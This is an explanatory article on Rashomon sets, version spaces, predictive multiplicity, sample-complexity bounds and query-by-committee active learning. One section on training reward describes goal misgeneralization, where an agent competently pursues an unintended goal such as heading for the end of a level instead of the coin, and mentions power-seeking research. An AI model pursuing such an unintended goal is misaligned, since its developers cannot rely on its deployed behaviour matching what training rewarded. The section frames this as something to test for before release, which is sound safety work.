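# Rashomon sets, version spaces and the multiplicity of near-optimal models

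## What it means for many models to fit the same data

In statistics and machine learning, many different models often fit the same data about equally well. This is called the multiplicity of near-optimal models. A learning algorithm normally returns only one of these models, but three lines of research study the whole collection, under the names version spaces, Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity. The same situation arises when developers train an agent by reward, because agents with quite different goals could earn the same score in training.

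The standard illustration comes from Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Suppose an analyst has 30 variables that might predict some quantity, and wants the best linear regression that uses only five of them. (A linear regression multiplies each chosen variable by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results.) There are 142,506 ways to choose the five variables, and each choice has its own best-fitting equation. Analysts usually keep the equation with the smallest squared error, but many others generally have errors within 1% of the smallest, whether the errors are measured on the original data or on a separate test set.

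Breiman writes out three such equations. One uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, another uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. Anyone who used these equations to decide which variables matter would reach a different conclusion from each one.

Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four people testify about a violent death. In Breiman's summary, the witnesses agree on the facts but give very different accounts of what happened. Different equations can likewise fit the same data but give different accounts of it.

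The three equations are an illustration and are not tied to a named dataset, but Breiman had seen the effect in his own experiments. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction) with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, it reached 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

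Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, show the effect in credit records from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, where the task is to predict who will default on a loan. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, reached 72.3% accuracy on test data. Logistic regression reached 73.1%. The researchers then scrambled one variable at a time to see how much each model relied on it. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of the logistic regression by 2%. For a variable measuring the burden of revolving debt, the figures were 3% and 23%. (Breiman also held that accurate models have to be complicated, a claim that Rudin and colleagues reject.)

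### Models, loss and data

A model, or hypothesis, is a function f that takes an input x, such as a credit history, and returns a prediction f(x). The hypothesis class H is the set of all models a learner can output. It might be every five-variable regression on Breiman's 30 variables, or every decision tree at most three questions deep. Designers choose the class, and any statement about "all the models that fit" depends on that choice.

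A loss function scores a prediction against the true answer y. For yes-or-no predictions, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Let L(f) be the average loss of model f on the training examples, and let m be the lowest average loss of any model in H.

The training examples are a sample from the training distribution, which is usually unknown. A developer wants low loss over that whole distribution, and L(f) only estimates it. Developers therefore set aside held-out data, examples from the same distribution that are not used in fitting. A good score on held-out data is evidence that a model has done more than memorize its training examples. It is much weaker evidence about inputs that the training distribution rarely or never produces, and two models can score equally well on held-out data but differ on such inputs.

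*Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) reports that the problem grew as models improved, contrary to the hope that a model that predicts nature very well would have to work like nature. The preceding decade's gains in vision and language came from searching ever larger classes of neural networks, and those classes turned out to contain many more ways to do well on a test set than researchers had imagined.

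### Version space, Rashomon set, predictive multiplicity

| Term | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Version space | {f in H : f(x) = y for every training example (x, y)} | All models in the class that get every training example right |
| Rashomon set, absolute tolerance | {f in H : L(f) ≤ m + ε} | All models whose loss exceeds the best by at most ε |
| Rashomon set, relative tolerance | {f in H : L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × m} | All models whose loss exceeds the best by at most the fraction ε of the best |
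| Predictive multiplicity | f(x) ≠ g(x) for some case x and some f and g in the Rashomon set | Near-optimal models that disagree about the same case |

The version space is the oldest of these ideas. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) introduced it together with candidate elimination, a procedure that removes hypotheses as examples contradict them. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set with an absolute tolerance, while *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses a relative one.

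The two forms can give very different sets for the same ε. Take ε = 0.02. If the best model has an error rate of 30%, the absolute form admits models with error rates up to 32%, and the relative form only up to 30.6%. If the best error rate is 1%, the limits are 3% and 1.02%. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) includes a variant that admits every model below a fixed loss, regardless of how well the best model does, plus one reference model so that the set is never empty. A claim that a Rashomon set is large therefore means little unless the form and ε are known. According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), a typical tolerance corresponds to a drop in accuracy of 1–3%.

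Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) argue in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that a tiny difference in training error is a poor reason to rule out a model, because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better in deployment.

With ε = 0, the Rashomon set contains only the models that tie for the lowest loss. If that loss is also zero, these models get every training example right, and the set is exactly the version space. When no model in the class fits perfectly, because the labels contain errors or the class is too narrow, the version space is empty, but the Rashomon set still contains the models with the lowest loss. For the two sets to match, L must also measure only errors. Xin and colleagues add a penalty for each leaf (endpoint) of a tree, so a large tree with no errors can have a higher loss than a small tree with no errors and be excluded from the set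 at ε = 0.

Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 data points and two yes-or-no features. Each of the four combinations of features has 25 points, and the correct label is "positive" when exactly one feature is present. The hypothesis class consists of linear classifiers, which split the data with a straight line and predict "positive" on one side of it. No straight line gets all four groups right, so the version space is empty. The lowest possible error rate is 25%, with one group wrong, and for each group, some line gets only that group wrong. The Rashomon set at ε = 0 therefore contains four different patterns of prediction. Any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 points, and all four never agree on any point.

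Predictive multiplicity depends on whether the models in a Rashomon set make different predictions, so a set of millions of models that all give the same answers has none. Marx and colleagues illustrate a pair of classifiers that agree on every training point but imply different things about which of two features is important. This pair raises Breiman's worry about explanations without any conflict over a particular person's prediction.

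Read strictly, their definition of predictive multiplicity covers only conflicts with one baseline model on the training examples. A version space can therefore never show predictive multiplicity, since all its members match the training labels. Its members can still conflict on new inputs, and the set of inputs where at least two members differ is called the disagreement region.

TheUNUSED term "empirical Rashomon set" has two meanings. Semenova and colleagues use it for the set as the table defines it, because that set is based on training loss. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) uses it only for the near-optimal models that someone has found, usually by retraining from different random starts. Below, the term has this narrower meaning. A sample of found models can prove that near-optimal models disagree, but not that they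 all agree, since the models nobody found might not.

### Training reward and goal

In reinforcement learning, a developer trains an agent by trial and error. The state is the situation the agent faces, such as the position of everything on a video game screen. An action is a move the agent can make in that state, and a policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. As the agent acts, the training program computes a number called the training reward and adjusts the policy to raise the total.

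The agent's goal here is the reward function it behaves as if it were maximizing, which implies nothing about inner wishes. The training reward is written in the developer's code, but the goal has to be inferred from what the agent does, and the two may differ. Suppose the reward is for collecting a coin, and during training the coin always lies at the end of the level. An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the end of the level will behave alike until somebody moves the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses its title phrase for cases where an agent competently pursues an unintended goal, and stresses that this can happen even if the reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term "goal misspecification" for the separate mistake of rewarding the wrong thing.

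*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" that closely resembles a version space, with reward functions in place of hypotheses and the agent's actions in place of labels. The set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in each state visited during training. In the coin game, it includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

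This set is built from the agent's behaviour, not its score, which matters when training is imperfect. If the agent sometimes takes actions that are suboptimal under the training reward, the training reward itself falls outside the set. A set of goals that fit the training reward would be more like a Rashomon set, because it would contain every goal whose pursuit earns close to the maximum score.

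With such a list, a developer could search for situations in which the listed goals would lead to different actions, and test the agent in those situations before releasing it. Where every listed goal would lead to acceptable behaviour, the developer would not need to know which one the agent had.

### Three ways to count models

"How many models fit?" has at least three answers, because one can count parameter settings, models as written down, or input-output functions.

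Parameter settings are the most numerous. A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons, and its parameters are mostly the weights on the connections between them. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes how swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the function the network computes. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons and a 158-digit number for a hundred. In networks of the common ReLU type, where a neuron outputs zero for any negative input and passes positive inputs through unchanged, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving those coming out also preserves the function. Any positive factor works in place of two, so a single function has infinitely many parameter settings.

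Counting models by their written descriptions gives a smaller number, but this count also includes duplicates. Mitchell's textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, uses the toy task of predicting from six weather attributes whether a man will enjoy his water sport. For each attribute, a hypothesis requires a particular value, accepts any value, or accepts none, which gives 5,120 possible descriptions. A hypothesis that accepts no value for even one attribute rejects every day, so 4,148 of the descriptions make the same prediction, "never". Counting these as one leaves 973 distinct functions.

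Real Rashomon sets can contain many different trees that compute the same function. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two trees that both answer "yes" only if two conditions hold, but check them in opposite orders. In the paper's experiments on COMPAS, a dataset on whether people were arrested again within two years of leaving prison, there were 12,785 near-optimal trees on average, and merging logically equivalent trees reduced this to 2,135.

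That count was still too high. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, also took into account that the answers to questions about one numerical variable constrain each other (anyone under 30 is under 40), and the COMPAS count fell to 641, a twentieth of the original. The reduction varies a good deal between datasets, and for a breast cancer dataset the same method cut 24,052 trees only to 4,267. Some of those remaining trees may not differ in practice, because two trees can count as distinct functions when they differ only on impossible inputs, such as a cell nucleus with a large area and a small perimeter.

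The size of a Rashomon set means little unless we know whether it measures functions or parameters. Semenova and colleagues define the set over functions but sometimes compute its volume over parameters, for convenience. Breiman did not explain how he told his 32 neural network minima apart. If he compared weights, some of the minima could be the same network with its neurons reordered, though his remark that each one "gave a different picture" suggests that he meant different functions.

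The number of goals that fit the training data also depends on what counts as a different goal. Multiplying every value of a reward function by a positive number, such as two, produces a new formula but leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Infinitely many formulas are therefore compatible with training in the coin game, but they might lead to only two different behaviours once the coin has moved.

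## Version spaces: keeping every hypothesis that fits all the examples

Mitchell presented version spaces in 1977 in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. A program that keeps only one rule at a time may have to undo earlier choices when a new example contradicts that rule. Mitchell's procedure, candidate elimination, never has to backtrack because it keeps every rule that fits the examples seen so far.

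The obvious way to find the version space is to list every hypothesis in the class and cross off each one that gets an example wrong. In *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, Mitchell calls this method List-Then-Eliminate and considers it unrealistic for all but the most trivial classes, since it requires listing every hypothesis first. Candidate elimination finds the same set but stores only its most specific and most general members.

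### The ordering and the two boundaries

Suppose a learner sees objects that are red or blue, crosses or rings, and on the left or the right, so eight different objects are possible. A teacher labels some of them positive or negative, according to a rule the learner has to work out. The hypotheses are conjunctions, meaning lists of requirements that an object must meet in full. For each of the three attributes, a hypothesis either requires one value or accepts both, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses, such as "red", "red cross" and "cross on the right". One of the 27, "anything", has no requirements. A 28th hypothesis, "never", rejects every object.

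One hypothesis is more general than another if it accepts everything the other accepts and something else. "Red" is more general than "red cross", which is more general than "red cross on the right". Some pairs can't be ordered this way, such as "red" and "cross", because each accepts objects that the other rejects.

Candidate elimination keeps two sets of hypotheses. The specific boundary, S, contains every surviving hypothesis for which no other survivor is more specific. The general boundary, G, contains every surviving hypothesis for which no other survivor is more general. In a finite class, these two sets determine the whole version space, because a hypothesis survives exactly when it is at least as general as some member of S and at least as specific as some member of G.

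To prove this, suppose a hypothesis h lies between s in S and g in G. Since s accepts every positive example and h accepts everything s accepts, h accepts every positive example. Since g rejects every negative example and h rejects everything g rejects, h rejects every negative example. So h fits all the data. Conversely, start from any hypothesis that fits the data and keep moving to a more general one that also fits, for as long as there is one. In a finite class this must end at a member of G. Moving to more specific hypotheses ends at a member of S in the same way.

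When a positive example arrives, the procedure deletes any member of G that rejects it. It then replaces any member of S that rejects it with the narrowest generalizations that accept it, keeping only those at least as specific as some member of G. When a negative example arrives, the procedure deletes any member of S that accepts it. It then replaces any member of G that accepts it with the broadest specializations that reject it, keeping only those at least as general as some member of S. After either update, it removes from S any hypothesis more general than another member of S, and from G any hypothesis more specific than another member of G.

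### Three examples, step by step

| Example | S | G | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | never | anything | 28 |
| Red cross on the right: positive | red cross on the right | anything | 8 |
| Blue ring on the left: negative | red cross on the right | red; cross; on the right | 7 |
| Blue cross on the right: negative | red cross on the right | red | 4 |

At the start, S contains only "never" and G only "anything", and all 28 hypotheses lie between them. The teacher then labels a red cross on the right positive. "Never" rejects this object, so the narrowest hypothesis that accepts it, the full description "red cross on the right", replaces "never" in S. "Anything" accepts the object and stays in G. For each attribute, a surviving hypothesis must either require this object's value or accept both values, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hypotheses.

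The next example is a blue ring on the left, labeled negative. The hypothesis "anything" accepts it and is therefore eliminated. The other seven hypotheses remain, because they already rejected any object that differs from the positive example in every respect. The new G contains the three broadest hypotheses that reject the ring and still accept the positive example. One requires only red, another only a cross, and the third only the right-hand side.

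The last example, a blue cross on the right, is also negative but differs from the positive example only in colour. "Red" doesn't match it, so "red" stays in G. "Cross" matches it and has to be narrowed, and the only way to do that while still matching the positive example is to change it to "red cross". That is more specific than "red", which is already in G, so the procedure leaves it out of G. "On the right" is narrowed to "red on the right" and left out for the same reason. The four remaining hypotheses are "red", "red cross", "red on the right" and "red cross on the right". All of them require red, so this near miss has settled the colour.

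The learner has not identified the rule, but it can already classify some objects it has never seen. All four hypotheses reject a blue cross on the left and a blue ring on the right, so both objects are negative whichever hypothesis is correct. The learner can find such agreement by checking only G and S. If every member of G rejects an object, all the remaining hypotheses reject it, and if every member of S accepts an object, they all accept it.

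The disagreement region consists of the other three unseen objects, all of them red. Two of the four hypotheses accept a red cross on the left, two accept a red ring on the right, and one accepts a red ring on the left. One could take a majority vote, and Mitchell notes that the vote gives the most probable answer if all the hypotheses were equally probable to begin with. Under that assumption a red ring on the left has a 25% chance of being positive. (If the learner can choose its next example, an object from this region is the natural choice, since a label for any other object would eliminate nothing.)

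If the teacher now labels a red cross on the left and a red ring on the right as positive, S widens first to "red cross" and then to "red", which makes it identical to G. The learner has then identified the rule after seeing five of the eight objects. The order of the five does not affect the result, because the version space contains every hypothesis that fits all of them.

### Why a learner needs a bias

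The learner could classify those two blue objects only because its class was so small. There are 2^8 = 256 ways to label eight objects, and the conjunctions cover 28 of them, leaving out rules such as "red or cross". Giving the learner all 256 labelings would guarantee that the true rule is in its class, but Mitchell argued in 1980 that such a learner cannot generalize at all.

Suppose the class contains every labeling of n items and the learner has seen labels for k of them. The data fix those k labels and leave the others free, so 2^(n−k) hypotheses remain. Changing a hypothesis's label for an unseen item x doesn't affect how well it fits the data, so the remaining hypotheses form pairs that differ only on x, and exactly half of them accept x. In the example, three labels leave 2^5 = 32 hypotheses, which split 16 to 16 on each of the five unseen objects. The learner can't be sure of the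 rule until it has seen the labels of all eight objects, and by then it has no labels left to predict.

Mitchell writes that a learner without prior assumptions "has no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances". He calls a learner's assumptions its inductive bias, and defines them as the smallest set of premises that, together with the data, logically implies its predictions. A candidate elimination program that answers only when all the surviving hypotheses agree has a single premise, that the true hypothesis is in the class. If it is, and the labels are correct, it must be among the survivors, so any classification they all agree on is correct.

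A learner can also have a stronger bias. Mitchell's Find-S procedure returns the most specific hypothesis that fits the positive examples. After the three examples above, it would return "red cross on the right" and classify every other object as negative, including the three red ones on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. It also assumes that an object is negative unless the learner can prove otherwise. At the other extreme, a program that only memorizes its examples assumes nothing and never classifies a new object.

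Proofs of this kind establish exact facts about the whole set of surviving hypotheses, without sampling that could miss some of them. But the survivors' agreement is evidence about the world only if the true hypothesis is in the class, and the data may not show when it is missing. Suppose the true rule is "red, or else a cross on the left". It gives all three training examples the same labels as before, so the same four conjunctions survive. All four reject a blue cross on the left, which the true rule accepts.

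Sometimes the data show that a hypothesis class is too narrow. In an example from Mitchell's water-sport task, the man enjoys his sport on a sunny day and on a cloudy day, but not on a rainy day that is otherwise the same. Any conjunction that accepts both good days has to ignore the sky, so it also accepts the rainy day. No hypothesis in the class fits all three examples, and the version space is therefore empty.

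### How many examples are enough

A learner may not need to narrow the version space to a single hypothesis if every hypothesis left in it is nearly right. Haussler (1988), in *Quantifying Inductive Bias*, calculated how many examples make this likely. In his bound, ε is an error rate (the probability that a hypothesis misclassifies a random object), not the tolerance that defines a Rashomon set.

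Call a hypothesis bad if its error rate is above ε. It classifies one random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, where |H| is its size, so the probability that any bad hypothesis survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this below a chosen risk δ, it is enough to have

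m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With |H| = 28 and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to 20 × (3.33 + 3.00), or 127 examples after rounding up. With at least that many, there is a 95% chance that every hypothesis in the version space has an error rate of at most 5%.

The formula requires that many examples even for eight objects because random draws repeat and some objects seldom turn up. The formula is more useful in larger problems, because the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses in the class. With 20 two-valued attributes there are about a million possible objects and 3.5 billion conjunctions, but 500 examples are enough for the same guarantee. If the class instead contained every possible labeling of those million objects, the formula would require about 14.5 million examples, many times the number of objects, which is consistent with Mitchell's argument.

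For an infinite class, ln|H| is infinite and can't measure bias. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, instead uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of objects that a class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each hypothesis accepts the sizes within some interval. Two different sizes can be labeled in all four ways, because an interval can contain both, neither, or either one alone. With three sizes, no interval contains the smallest and the largest but not the middle one. The dimension is therefore 2, although there are infinitely many intervals. A class with a lower dimension has a stronger bias and needs fewer examples.

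The guarantee covers every surviving hypothesis, however the learner found it. Haussler (1989), in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, calls a version space ε-exhausted once it contains no hypothesis with an error rate above ε. He points out that even if the true hypothesis is outside the class, any surviving hypotheses are still probably good approximations to it.

The guarantee requires the examples to be drawn independently from the distribution on which the learner will later be judged. Haussler's results are "distribution-free" in the sense that they hold for any training distribution, but they don't cover a learner trained on one distribution and judged on another.

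Suppose training only ever produces red crosses on the right, which are positive, and blue rings on the left, which are negative. Seven hypotheses classify both objects correctly, so all seven survive however long training lasts. Each has an error rate of zero on the training distribution, so the guarantee easily holds. Yet the seven disagree about each of the other six objects. For instance, "red" accepts a red ring on the left, and "cross" rejects it. If the hypotheses instead described what an agent had learned to pursue, more data of the same kind would still not separate them.

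### When the boundaries grow

Storing only S and G saves a lot of space if both sets stay small. For conjunctions, S never contains more than one hypothesis, but Haussler showed in 1988 that G can grow exponentially with the number of examples.

For example, suppose there are 20 yes-or-no attributes, arranged in ten pairs. The positive example has all 20. Each of the ten negative examples lacks both attributes of a different pair but has all the others. To reject a negative example, a hypothesis must require at least one attribute from the missing pair. The most general hypotheses therefore require exactly one attribute from each pair, so after eleven examples G has 2^10 = 1,024 members. With 30 pairs and 31 examples, G would have more than a billion.

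Hirsh (1992), in *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, avoided this problem by keeping S but replacing G with a list of the negative examples, which holds the same information and grows by only one entry per negative example. To find out whether any surviving conjunction accepts a new object, the learner widens S just enough to accept the object and checks whether the result also accepts anything on the list. In the red-cross example, widening "red cross on the right" to accept a blue cross on the left gives "cross". That also accepts the blue cross on the right, which is on the list, so no survivor accepts the new object. Widening S to accept a red ring on the left gives "red", which rejects everything on the list, so at least one survivor accepts that object.

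Hirsh (1997), in *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, dropped S as well. The learner instead answers its questions about a version space by checking whether any hypothesis in the class fits a given set of labels. To find out whether the remaining hypotheses agree about an object, it adds the object to the data as a positive example and looks for a hypothesis that fits, then repeats the search with the object as a negative example. If the search succeeds for only one of the two labels, the remaining hypotheses all agree on that label.

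This helps only where it is easy to find a hypothesis that fits, and Haussler's 1989 paper describes a simple class where doing so is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Each example is a scene with two objects, and a hypothesis might be "the scene contains a small red object". The problem is hard because the learner does not know which object made the scene positive. Haussler also constructs 2n + 2 examples, with 2n attributes, that exactly 2^n hypotheses fit. None of these hypotheses is more general than another, so S and G each contain the whole version space, and storing only the boundaries saves no space.

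### When a label is wrong

Candidate elimination also treats every label as certain. If the true rule among the four surviving hypotheses is "red" and the teacher mislabels a red cross on the left as negative, the procedure deletes "red" and "red cross" because both accept that object. This permanently removes the true rule and leaves only "red on the right" and "red cross on the right". If the teacher then correctly labels a red ring on the left as positive, neither hypothesis fits, and the version space is empty.

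An empty set shows that something is wrong, but not which label was wrong or whether the class is too narrow. The result would have been worse if the teacher had next shown a red ring on the right, correctly labeled positive. Only "red on the right" would have survived, so S and G would have matched. That normally means learning is complete, but the learner would have settled on a false rule. The mistake would come to light only when the learner was shown a red object on the left with the correct label. Mitchell writes that poor performance on noisy data has limited the method's practical use.

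Hirsh's *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency* deals with noise in which a small change to the description of any incorrect example would make it correct. His generalized version space keeps the hypotheses that classify every example correctly and those that miss some examples only slightly. In effect, the learner builds a version space for each example, containing every hypothesis that fits either the example or a slightly altered copy of it, and then intersects these sets.

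Suppose the rule accepts every part up to some maximum width, and the data include a positive part measured at 5.1 cm and a negative one at 5.0 cm. No maximum fits both. If the measurements could be off by 0.2 cm, the positive part might really be 4.9 cm wide and the negative one 5.2 cm, so any maximum from 4.9 cm up to just under 5.2 cm is kept. The method would not help with a 2 cm part mislabeled as negative, because no small change in its width would make that label correct. Hirsh presents his approach as a solution to a special case of the noise problem.

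A learner can tolerate ordinary labeling mistakes if it keeps every hypothesis that misclassifies no more than a small fraction of the examples. Haussler's 1989 paper extends the guarantee to this larger set. The probability that any hypothesis misclassifies less than a fraction ε/2 of the m examples, but has a true error rate above ε, is less than 8 × Π(2m) × e^(−εm/16), where Π(2m) is the largest number of different ways the class can label 2m objects. For the 28 hypotheses of the red-cross example, Π(2m) is at most 28, and with ε = δ = 0.05 the formula requires 2,691 examples, compared with 127 when the learner keeps only hypotheses that fit perfectly. Haussler thought further work would probably reduce the constants. This set is similar to a Rashomon set, but its cut-off is a fixed error rate.

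## Query by committee: choosing examples on which the candidates disagree

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labeled, and it often needs far fewer labels than a learner that takes examples as they come. This is useful when data are easy to collect but expensive to label. In speech recognition, for example, a computer can collect recordings automatically, but a person has to transcribe them.

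Suppose every number from 0 to 1 is labelled negative if it is below some unknown threshold and positive otherwise. The version space is the interval between the largest number known to be negative and the smallest known to be positive. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in this interval, and the learner guesses a threshold at random from it, the probability that the guess misclassifies a random number from 0 to 1 is one third of the interval's length.

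After n random examples, the interval has an expected length of 2/(n + 2), so the error falls roughly as 1/n. Progress slows because most new examples land outside the interval, where earlier labels already determine the answer. If the learner instead requests the label of the midpoint each time, each label halves the interval, and the error falls as 2^(−n). After twenty labels, the interval has an expected length of 1/11 with random examples and is shorter than a millionth with midpoints.

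### Drawing a committee from the version space

In most hypothesis classes the version space has a complicated shape, and nobody can calculate which input would cut it in half. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) uses random sampling instead. The learner draws a committee of an even number of hypotheses at random from the version space, looks for an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative, and asks for its label. It then repeats the process with a new committee drawn from what remains of the version space. Larger committees bring each query closer to an exact halving.

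The measure of progress is information gain. Before seeing any data, the learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and the probability of the version space is the total for the hypotheses still in it. The information gain of a label is the logarithm, in base 2, of this probability before the label divided by the probability after it. If an input splits the version space into shares F and 1 − F, the expected gain is

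−F log₂ F − (1 − F) log₂(1 − F).

An even split gives one bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can provide. A 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits on average and a 99–1 split only 0.08.

The smallest committee has two members. For each randomly drawn input, the learner draws two hypotheses and asks for the label only if they disagree. If a drawn hypothesis predicts one of the two labels with probability F, the pair disagrees with probability 2F(1 − F), which is 50% for an even split, 18% for a 90–10 split and 2% for a 99–1 split. The learner therefore skips most of the inputs whose labels would teach it little.

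Seung and colleagues analyzed two problems, the first of which is the threshold problem, which they call the high-low game. With random examples, the expected information gain shrinks in proportion to the interval and approaches zero. With a two-member committee, it stays at 0.84 bits per query however short the interval gets, so the error typically falls as about 2^(−0.84n).

The second problem is to learn a perceptron, a classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Random examples again reduce the error only in inverse proportion to their number, while committee queries eventually reduce it exponentially. Early in training, though, the two-member committee did hardly better than random examples. The perceptron result is less secure than the threshold result because it rests on an approximation from statistical physics, which Seung and colleagues compared with simulations.

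Finding a query also takes longer as learning proceeds. Once the error is down to 0.1%, two random survivors disagree on only about one input in a thousand, so the learner has to look through about a thousand inputs to find its next query.

### When information gain lowers the error

High information gain does not always mean low error. Freund, Seung and colleagues give an example in *Information, prediction, and query by committee* with two unknown thresholds, where each input consists of a number and an indication of which threshold applies to it. The version space is a rectangle, with one side for each threshold. A learner that always queries the midpoint of the first side gains one bit per query but learns nothing about the second threshold. The error is one sixth of the sum of the two side lengths. Both sides start at length 1 and the second never shrinks, so the error starts at 1/3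 and never falls below 1/6.

A committee that filters random inputs avoids this problem. Half of the inputs concern the second threshold, and once the first side is short, nearly all the disagreements are about the second. Filtering also keeps the questions meaningful. When Baum and Lang let a program learning to read handwriting construct its own images to ask about, many contained no recognizable character.

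Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, proved that for a two-member committee, information gain does control the error, on one condition. There must be some fixed number g above zero such that, whatever version space the procedure reaches, its next query has an expected gain of more than g bits. If the class has Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the procedure stops with an error below ε after fewer than

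(10(d + 1)/g) × ln(4m/δ)

labels. Here m is a limit on the number of unlabeled inputs it examines, which grows roughly as 1/ε. In the high-low game, with d = 1, g = 0.84 and δ = 0.05, the formula allows 444 labels for an error of 5% and 728 for an error of one in a million. The constants are generous (a learner that could ask about midpoints would need about 20 labels for the smaller error), but an error 50,000 times smaller costs less than twice as many labels.

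The proof assumes that each query gains more than g bits on average, so the information from n queries grows in proportion to n. The labels of all m random inputs seen so far, including those the learner skipped, must contain at least as much information, but that total grows only with the logarithm of m. So the gaps between queries must grow exponentially, which means that the committee members disagree more and more rarely. In this setting the truth is like a random draw from the version space, so the chance that two members disagree equals the chance that one member is wrong. The error must therefore also fall exponentially with the number of queries.

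Whether the condition holds depends on the problem. For one class of problems in which flat planes cut the version space, Freund and colleagues show that the gain always exceeds 0.672 bits in any number of dimensions, and extend the analysis to perceptrons. Random examples do badly in high dimensions because a random plane usually leaves nearly all of the version space on one side. The theorem also assumes that the labels contain no errors, that the true rule is in the class, and that the learner starts with the right probabilities and can draw hypotheses at random from the version space.

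### Asking wherever the survivors disagree

An older rule, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed in 1990, needs no probabilities over hypotheses. The learner looks at inputs one at a time and requests a label whenever at least two surviving hypotheses disagree about the input. Such inputs make up the disagreement region. If all the surviving hypotheses agree, the learner uses the label they agree on. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, calls this the least one could expect of an active learner, since it never requests a label it can infer but doesn't search for the most informative inputs. It requests a label whether one hypothesis in a billion disagrees with the rest or the hypotheses split evenly.

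The learner doesn't need to store the version space to follow this rule. It can run Hirsh's two searches, one for each possible label, and ask for the label only if both succeed.

How many labels the rule saves depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks as the remaining hypotheses get closer to the true one. Hanneke's disagreement coefficient, θ, measures this. If D(r) is the probability that, on a random input, there is disagreement among the hypotheses that differ from the true one on at most a fraction r of inputs, then θ is the supremum of D(r)/r over all r > 0.

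For thresholds on a line with evenly spread inputs, θ is 2. A threshold that differs from the true one on at most 1% of inputs can lie up to 1% of the line's length to either side of it, so the disagreement region covers 2% of the line. If the hypotheses are intervals, θ depends on the length of the true interval. It is 4 if the interval covers half the line and 100 if it covers 1%. When the true interval covers only 1%, a tiny interval anywhere on the line differs from it on little more than 1% of inputs, so hypotheses with very low error can still disagree about every point. For planes through the centre of a sphere in d dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over its surface, θ is between 0.79√d and 3.14√d.

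Hanneke proves that when θ is finite and some hypothesis fits perfectly, the error falls exponentially with the number of labels, apart from logarithmic terms. The proof repeatedly halves the probability of the disagreement region, the only place where surviving hypotheses can be wrong. After a batch of labels from that region, whose size is roughly proportional to θ times the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, every survivor has an error rate of at most 1/(2θ) within it. Over all inputs, its error rate is then at most the region's probability divided by 2θ. By the definition of θ, hypotheses that close to the truth disagree on a region whose probability is at most θ times this bound, or half that of the old region. For a finite class, the lecture notes *Binary Classification* (Cano, Rafieian and colleagues, 2018) give a batch size of 2θ ln(|H|/δ). With 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds and δ =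 0.05, about 40 labels halve the largest error that any survivor could have.

All of these methods choose among inputs from the training distribution. In the earlier example, where training included only red crosses on the right and blue rings on the left, an active learner would do no better than a passive one. It would ask about each of the two objects at most once and would never see an input in the disagreement region. Someone would have to supply different objects to separate the seven surviving hypotheses.

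### Candidates that no question can split

Even when the right inputs are available, there may be no good question to ask. In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), Dasgupta gives an example in which the inputs lie on a circle and each hypothesis divides them with a straight line. One hypothesis labels every point positive. Each of the 1/ε others labels only the points in its own small slice negative, and each slice contains a fraction ε of the inputs. The slices don't overlap.

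A positive answer for a point in one slice eliminates only the hypothesis belonging to that slice. With ε = 0.001 there are 1,000 slices, and a learner has to check about 500 of them for an even chance of finding the negative one. Random examples need a number of labels of the same order, so the freedom to choose saves almost nothing. (The disagreement coefficient reflects the problem: these hypotheses differ from "all positive" on only 0.1% of inputs each, but between them they make every input disputed.)

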